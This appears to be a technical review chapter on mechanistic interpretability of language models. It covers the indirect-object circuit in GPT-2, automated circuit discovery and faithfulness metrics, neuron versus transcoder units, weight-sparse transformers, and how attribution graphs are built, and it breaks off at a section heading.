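Like other gradient-based measures, this estimate can be far too small when attention is nearly all on one token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, one with a weight of 0.99. If patching removes the gap of 4.6 between their scores, that weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.49. The slope at the start is 0.0099, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.05. Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the original and patched scores. Using the midpoints of five equal steps gives an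 estimate of 0.49.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which heads form a circuit and what information each part uses. The experimenter replaces each activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If performance doesn't drop, the discarded details weren't needed on those prompts. Other hypotheses may also pass, especially vague ones that allow few replacements.

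Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, note that the full procedure is often impractical because it treats each of the model's many paths from input to output separately.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues filled their 15 templates with 100 first names and 20 common places and objects, in both orders of the two names. Working backwards from the logits with path patching, they found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes:

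| Class | Heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend from the last "to" to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Attend from "to" to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from John |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy "John" to the token after it, "went" |
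| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested each group's supposed role separately. For the Name Movers, they fed the vector for a name through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

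To find out what the S-Inhibition heads write, they also patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which the repeated name had a different position, a different identity, or both. Inverting only the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and inverting both signals lowered it to −3.16. The sentences that invert both signals are ordinary examples of the task with the two people's roles swapped, so by symmetry the corrupted value should be about −3.55. On that assumption, the four S-Inhibition heads account for 6.71 of the 7.10 gap, or about 95%.

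The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads. This test resembles a single step of causal scrubbing, because the hypothesis treats those sentences as equivalent. The induction heads unexpectedly supply a position here instead of copying the next token.

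### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it except the MLP layers, which they left intact in all their experiments, and compared the result with the full model. The circuit's logit difference differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the Negative and Backup Name Movers and a few minor heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. Completeness is a stricter test, which requires the circuit and the model to still agree after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, while the simpler circuit did not. But when they searched for the subsets that caused the most disagreement,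 they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and both circuits failed about equally badly.

The minimality test checks whether each head affects the result after the researchers remove some other set of heads. All 26 heads passed, each changing the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

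Completeness is hard partly because of the Backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads began to write the correct name, and one Negative Name Mover switched to supporting it. The eight Backup heads are those outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the removal. Only four of them closely resemble Name Movers. Wang and colleagues guess that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

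Backup behaviour makes ablation understate a head's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study in which backups replaced about 70% of a missing component's effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

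Later work has narrowed what the circuit explains. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found that the model completes only about 80% of its prompts correctly. A logit difference involves only the two names, so a circuit can explain the choice between Mary and John without explaining why the model produces a name at all.

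### Automated search

Researchers put considerable effort into finding the 26 heads by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which automates the patching. ACDC starts at the output, works backwards, and tries resample ablation on each edge in turn. If the output barely changes, it drops the edge and continues with the smaller graph. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand, but it needs a separate pass for each edge, and its result depends on how much change in the output the user accepts.

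*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every edge by the gradient method and keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP can't use KL divergence, the distance between output distributions that ACDC's developers recommended, because that distance is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. Other methods learn a mask that keeps as few edges as possible while preserving the output. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, automated methods don't explain what the nodes they find do.

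Mueller and colleagues compared such methods on four tasks in four language models. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, and $m$ is the logit difference. They plot $f$ against circuit size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that no single cut-off decides the ranking. One score, CMD, is the area between this curve and 1, with 0 as the best value. These are the results for the indirect-object task:

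| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, possibly because it needs so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also measures one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. The main comparison does not include ACDC.

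Three teams entered eight further methods in a 2025 competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples. The second approach scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Qwen. But on a multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

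The benchmark's other score, CPR, is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The winning entry, an average of several methods, scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, so its circuits typically favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can do this by omitting components that suppress the right name, such as the Negative Name Movers. CPR is therefore useful for finding components that support a behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how the whole model works.

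### Do the scores depend on the test?

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any faithfulness test: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what to substitute for the ablated activations; at which token positions; in which direction; and whether to change the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. With edge ablation at the specified token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

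A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 85%, while dividing first gives 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a good average.

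One reply is that different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that should only choose between names. They also studied small transformers compiled from known programs. Automated methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but the reference circuit was based on zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When the same ablation was used for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A researcher should therefore state the ablation as part of the claim, though this doesn't help when several ablations seem equally reasonable and lead to different results.

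Fixing the ablation doesn't remove every problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method and found that faithfulness was sometimes higher for the worse one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit with six kinds of test, including one for whether a search finds the same circuit in a fresh sample of the data. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a single threshold, selecting the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness.

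Circuits found automatically can also fail on the sentences used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran EAP on variants of the indirect-object task and kept 5% of GPT-2's edges. The circuit found from two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. The circuit found from three-person sentences scored −0.85 on three-person sentences. Because both circuits scored so low on the sentences they were found from, they are weak evidence about whether the model uses a different mechanism for three people. The low scores may be due to the circuits' size and the search method.

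### Do published circuits pass formal tests?

Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three statistical tests to six published circuits. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. The second checks whether performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance. The third checks whether any of the circuit's edges matter no more than randomly added ones. Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the second and third, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The indirect-object circuit and the year-comparison circuit failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% in the year-comparison circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

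The first test is very strict. The circuit has to outscore the model on roughly 40% to 60% of the prompts, so a circuit that scored 0.01 lower on every prompt would fail. Wang and colleagues had reported a shortfall of 13%, so the failure isn't surprising. The redundant edges are a more serious criticism, because they mean the circuit contains connections the explanation doesn't need.

The same study also found evidence in favor of these circuits. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges, so it isn't an arbitrary selection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the experimental set-up and that they didn't measure how often their first two tests miss a real failure.

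### Can several circuits explain one behaviour?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. In larger networks with five neurons per layer, the median number of explanations was 910,000.

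Networks this small may not be representative. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, and language models learn far more tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

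The 85 circuits only had to produce the right output. A completeness test could eliminate some of them, because it would reject a circuit if the model could still do the task without it. But interventions don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

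They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. The indirect-object circuit meets this standard to some extent, since it led to the correct prediction that repeating Mary's name would cause errors. But the predictions of competing circuits can match on every prompt tested so far and still differ on a new kind of sentence, so applying the pragmatic standard requires testing prompts where the predictions differ.

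## Choosing the units for the MLP layers

The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John contains only attention heads. To include the MLP layers, an analyst first has to choose which units to use as nodes. The model's own neurons are the obvious choice and need no extra training. Many researchers have instead trained a second network to supply the units, and a group at OpenAI has trained language models whose own units are easier to interpret.

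### What a neuron reads and writes

Path expansion can't pass through a neuron's activation function, but it works on either side of it. For a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues write the inputs to the neurons as

$$a_{\text{pre}} = \Big(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\Big)\cdot t$$

The rows of $W_I$ are the neurons' input weights. An entry of $W_I W_E$ is how much the current token raises or lowers a neuron's input, and an entry of $W_I W_{OV}^h W_E$ is a token's effect on that input per unit of attention it gets from head $h$. The MLP layer's output matrix is $W_O^m$, and an entry of $W_U W_O^m$ is the change in a logit per unit of a neuron's activation.

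A neuron can do something that a single head can't. The head that learned "keep… in mind" and "keep… at bay" also had to raise "keep… in bay" and "keep… at mind". Now add a ReLU neuron with an input weight of 1 for "in" as the current token, a weight of 2 for "keep" through that head, and a bias of −1.5. Each unit of its activation raises "mind" by 6. The attention weights on "keep" are 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", as before:

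| Text | Current token | "keep" via the head | Input with bias | Activation | Added to "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep… in | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| keep… at | 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "in" without "keep" | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires only when both words are present, so it can raise "mind" after "keep… in" and leave "keep… at" alone.

Elhage and colleagues compare these weights to those in InceptionV1, where a neuron has a separate set of weights for each relative position in the image. A transformer neuron has a separate set for each head, and the head's attention pattern determines which positions they apply to. For a head that always attends to the previous token, the two arrangements are mathematically the same.

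If we ignore the final normalisation, the output formula captures a neuron's full effect only in the model's last MLP layer. Neurons in earlier layers also affect the output indirectly, through later layers, and in a deep model their direct effect may be a small part of what they do.

### Reading a neuron's page

Researchers usually summarize a unit on one page. The page shows text snippets on which the unit is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and lists the tokens whose logits the unit raises or lowers most. For a neuron, the page can also include the largest entries of the input expansion, which show the tokens that excite it directly or through particular heads.

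The page for the neuron above would show phrases like "keep that in mind" with "in" highlighted. "Mind" would top the list of promoted tokens, and the input weights would show that information about "keep" reaches the neuron through one head. The three kinds of evidence would be consistent, so an analyst could label the neuron "say 'mind' after 'keep… in'" with some confidence.

Real pages are often less clear. Snippets that show only the strongest activations can hide what the unit does the rest of the time. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become more interpretable at higher activations, so the top examples make a neuron look easier to interpret than it is. Their pages, which describe learned features, therefore also include examples at levels between the maximum and zero. One feature in their graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy"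 than to his name. The list of promoted tokens covers only the direct path to the logits, and it usually means little for units in early layers.

The same researchers checked their labels on arithmetic by running Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting each feature's activity over the grid. Many of the labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, one feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had labeled it as a feature for sums ending in 5 because of what came next in the snippets. They had also struggled to tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the dataset. They expect labels to be even less reliable for something like refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

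### Why the 2021 work made little progress

Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about heads. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers had reasons to expect neurons to be readable: they have a special status, they outnumber the stream's dimensions, and they don't have to carry everything, since information can bypass them through the stream.

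"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggested that MLP neurons might be in superposition, which would make each weight in the formulas above a mixture of unrelated connections. In a follow-up note from February 2023, Olah called the limited understanding of MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness and cited evidence from Black and colleagues that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. By then Miller and Neo had found a neuron for the word "an", but neurons with such a clear role were rare.

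### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, and rebuilds it from a long list of features $f$, of which only a few are active:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $g$ is a function such as the ReLU that sets many entries to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and activity in $f$.

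SAEs are limited as a tool for finding circuits because they decompose representations but not the computation between them. Suppose one SAE describes the input of an MLP layer and another its output. A "Dallas" feature in the first affects a "Texas" feature in the second through thousands of nonlinear neurons, and the effect depends on everything else in the input. An analyst can estimate the effect on a given prompt, but no fixed weight connects the two features.

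A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features work like neurons in a much wider and sparser layer. Each has an encoder vector that reads from the stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. If a feature in layer 3 has decoder vector $d$ and one in layer 8 has encoder vector $e$, their direct connection through the stream is the virtual weight $d \cdot e$, as in a path expansion.

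Transcoders trained separately for each layer tend to repeat themselves. When a model strengthens the same concept over several layers, each transcoder may learn its own copy, and the circuit becomes a long chain of near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature stand for the whole chain. The feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues, the features at layer $\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

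$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for errors and one for activity:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

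The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined into one vector. Without the factor for this vector's length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors. The tanh levels off at 1, so a strong feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately strong one. For example, doubling the tanh's argument from 3 to 6 raises the penalty by only half a percent. The penalty therefore favors a few strong features over many weak ones.

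The extra decoder vectors make a CLT large. The 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a feature in the first of these has 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the last has one. If each layer has the same number of features, the average is nine decoder vectors per feature, compared with one in a per-layer transcoder.

### Accuracy and cost in the 2025 work

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, and the larger ones were more accurate and had more interpretable features. These are the figures for the largest:

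| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Replacing the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its largest CLT left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest tokens, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. But the replacement model still approximates the original only roughly, which is why attribution graphs need a correction for the errors on each prompt.

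Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) scored better than per-layer transcoders on the team's measures of accuracy and interpretability, and their attribution graphs had shorter paths. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path length from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1.

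The shorter CLT graph is easier to read but may leave out part of what happened. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement, so it oversimplifies the computation if the model works this way.

Training takes enough compute to influence the choice of units. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed for two of Google's open models, assuming Nvidia H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 H100-hours. For the 9B model, which has 4.5 times as many parameters, a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 H100-hours, or 18 times as many.

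Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for this kind of training. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The saved activations would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes, partly by rounding the activations to 8-bit numbers, which introduced an error of 12.5%.

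### Features that are too narrow

Learned features often divide a concept more finely than an analyst wants, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had even narrower features. Adding features improves reconstruction but makes general concepts harder to find.

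In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a dictionary might contain a feature for US cities that doesn't activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. The sparsity penalty favors this because, if the New York feature also writes the "US city" direction, New York needs only one active feature instead of two. The general feature's page won't show these gaps unless someone tests the feature on the missing cities.

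Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand for each prompt. This is laborious, and it makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since different members of a group may be active on each. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which may allow general and specific features to coexist.

### The case for raw neurons

The evidence that neurons are unusable, which would justify using learned features despite these problems, is weaker than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. About 200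 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. The neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits.

Two changes produced this result. The first was to use the neurons' activations as units, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the output matrix, but these are stream coordinates and have no special status. The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which multiplies each activation by its gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation and the nonlinear factor of the activation function.

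RelP also needs a correction for the gated neurons in Llama, whose activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 both times, so the contributions add up to 12, twice the true value. RelP therefore halves the gradient. It needs one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

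They then traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic had studied with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. A language model had proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron, and a second model chose the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups that the CLT study had found. Changing the activations of a group altered the model's answer as expected for every group except the general "state" group, which had no effect on the top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

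This shows that some neurons have clear and important roles, but the explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, so the circuit as a whole may not be readable. A person would also struggle to follow the connections, since reaching 80% faithfulness on the agreement task took about 100,000 edges between neurons.

These findings seem to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who reported that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, which discards part of the model's computation. An analyst could instead keep all the neurons and use attribution to find the important ones. The objection is fair, but their own agreement test used SAEs, not a CLT, and grammatical number may be an unusually easy case for neurons. Neither paper compares a full set of neurons with a CLT on the same model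 and prompts, so the dispute remains open.

Some results about "neurons" don't help with this choice. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of units that keep Gemma-2-2B's output the same when the prompt is edited. On a sentiment task, an average of 1.5 units did this 92% of the time, compared with 46% for the three units with the highest attribution. But the units come from Circuit Tracer, which builds attribution graphs from a replacement model, so they appear to be transcoder features. The method also sets each unit to 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, so a unit may force an output that it has little influence on in normal use.

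### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a language model whose own neurons and weights are easy to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models trained this way on Python code. After each training step, the researchers zeroed all but the largest entries in every weight matrix, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

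They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a given loss when everything else was mean-ablated. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have only 41 edges in total, including those 9. Gao and colleagues therefore hope people could understand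 such a circuit without starting from a particular task.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistakenly close long nested lists with one bracket. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability that the researchers had not taken apart.

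Sparse models can't replace ordinary ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and some units in the more complex circuits still had several roles.

One way to apply the method to an existing dense model is to train a sparse model alongside it, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. In one test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change across sharply raised the dense model's probability of using the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers in these tests, so it isn't clear whether bridges would work on a large model.

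*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses single weights as its units and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. The comparison included OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an explanation based on one task may not cover everything the weight does.

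### What speaks for each choice

Neurons are the best starting point for a model that has no transcoder, and for comparing snapshots from a training run, where learned features would require extra computation. They also leave no reconstruction error. But even Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so anyone who chooses neurons will depend heavily on automatic descriptions and grouping.

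A transcoder makes more sense if a team plans to trace many prompts in one model, because it only has to be trained once. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. A CLT is probably the better choice for a first overview of a long computation. Per-layer transcoders are safer for studying how a signal develops from one layer to the next, because a CLT may merge those steps. An SAE is enough if the question is only whether a model represents something at a given point.

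Weight-sparse models are most useful for finding small mechanisms that researchers can look for in ordinary models, as with the bracket error. For tracing a prompt through an existing large model, the practical options are transcoders and neurons. Ameisen and colleagues designed their attribution graphs around CLTs, but they say the same steps also work with per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons.

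## Building and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the tokens of one prompt, the features active on it and the candidates for the next token affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues want the edges into a node to add up to its input, so they need a model whose parts interact linearly. Replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) mostly achieves this. But the replacement model often predicts a different token than the original model does, because errors in early layers compound in later ones. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt.

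### The local replacement model

They call the corrected version the local replacement model. Building it takes three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Compute the features from the original model's residual stream. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant error term.
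3. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their saved values.

If one coordinate of an MLP output is 2.0 and the features supply 1.7, the error term is 0.3. Adding all the error terms makes every activation and logit on this prompt equal to those in the original model.

This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. If someone suppresses a feature, the error term stays at 0.3 even if the transcoder's true error changes. Testing whether the two models respond alike requires intervening on the original model.

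### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

A feature that is active at three positions has three nodes, and an inactive feature has none.

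An edge is the source's activation times a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

- $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt.
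- $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The sum stops before the target's layer, because anything written later can't reach the target.
- $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a change to the stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position and layer. The triangle stands for stop-gradients, which make the software treat attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs as constants.
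- $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the encoder vector, the direction in the stream that the target reads.

Because the MLP outputs are constants here, $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ excludes every path through another feature. Each edge therefore represents a direct effect, and indirect effects appear as chains of edges. The Jacobian is itself a sum over paths. At each layer, a vector either continues along the residual stream at the same token position or moves through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the OV matrix.

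Suppose a feature at the word "Digital" in layer 3 has an activation of 4, and the target feature is in layer 8 at the last token. The only head that connects the two positions is in layer 5, and it gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.5. After passing through the head's OV circuit, the source feature's decoder vectors for layers 3 and 4 have a total dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. Ignoring normalisation, the virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The decoder vectors for layers 5 to 7 add nothing, because they write to the stream after the head has read it.

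The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, the value before the JumpReLU:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

This holds because the pre-activation is a dot product between the encoder vector and the stream. With attention and normalisation frozen, the stream at any position is a sum of vectors from embeddings, features and error terms, so the dot product splits into one term for each. If the other edges into the target are 1.1 from a token, −0.5 from a second feature and 0.2 from an error node, the target's pre-activation is 1.2 + 1.1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.0. Transcoders with bias terms add a constant to the sum.

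A single backward pass from the target gives $J^{\blacktriangledown}W_{\text{enc},t}$ for every earlier layer and position. Each edge then takes only dot products, so the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older methods of connecting features, which ablated them one at a time or used rougher gradient estimates. Edges computed from the backward pass are exact only for the local replacement model with attention held fixed.

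With per-layer transcoders, each feature has one decoder vector, so the sum over layers disappears. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for models that take images as well as text. Its graphs have nodes for embeddings, features and logits, but no error nodes. Without error nodes, the edges into a feature account for its whole input only if the transcoders are perfect, and the graph doesn't show how much is missing.

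### Pruning

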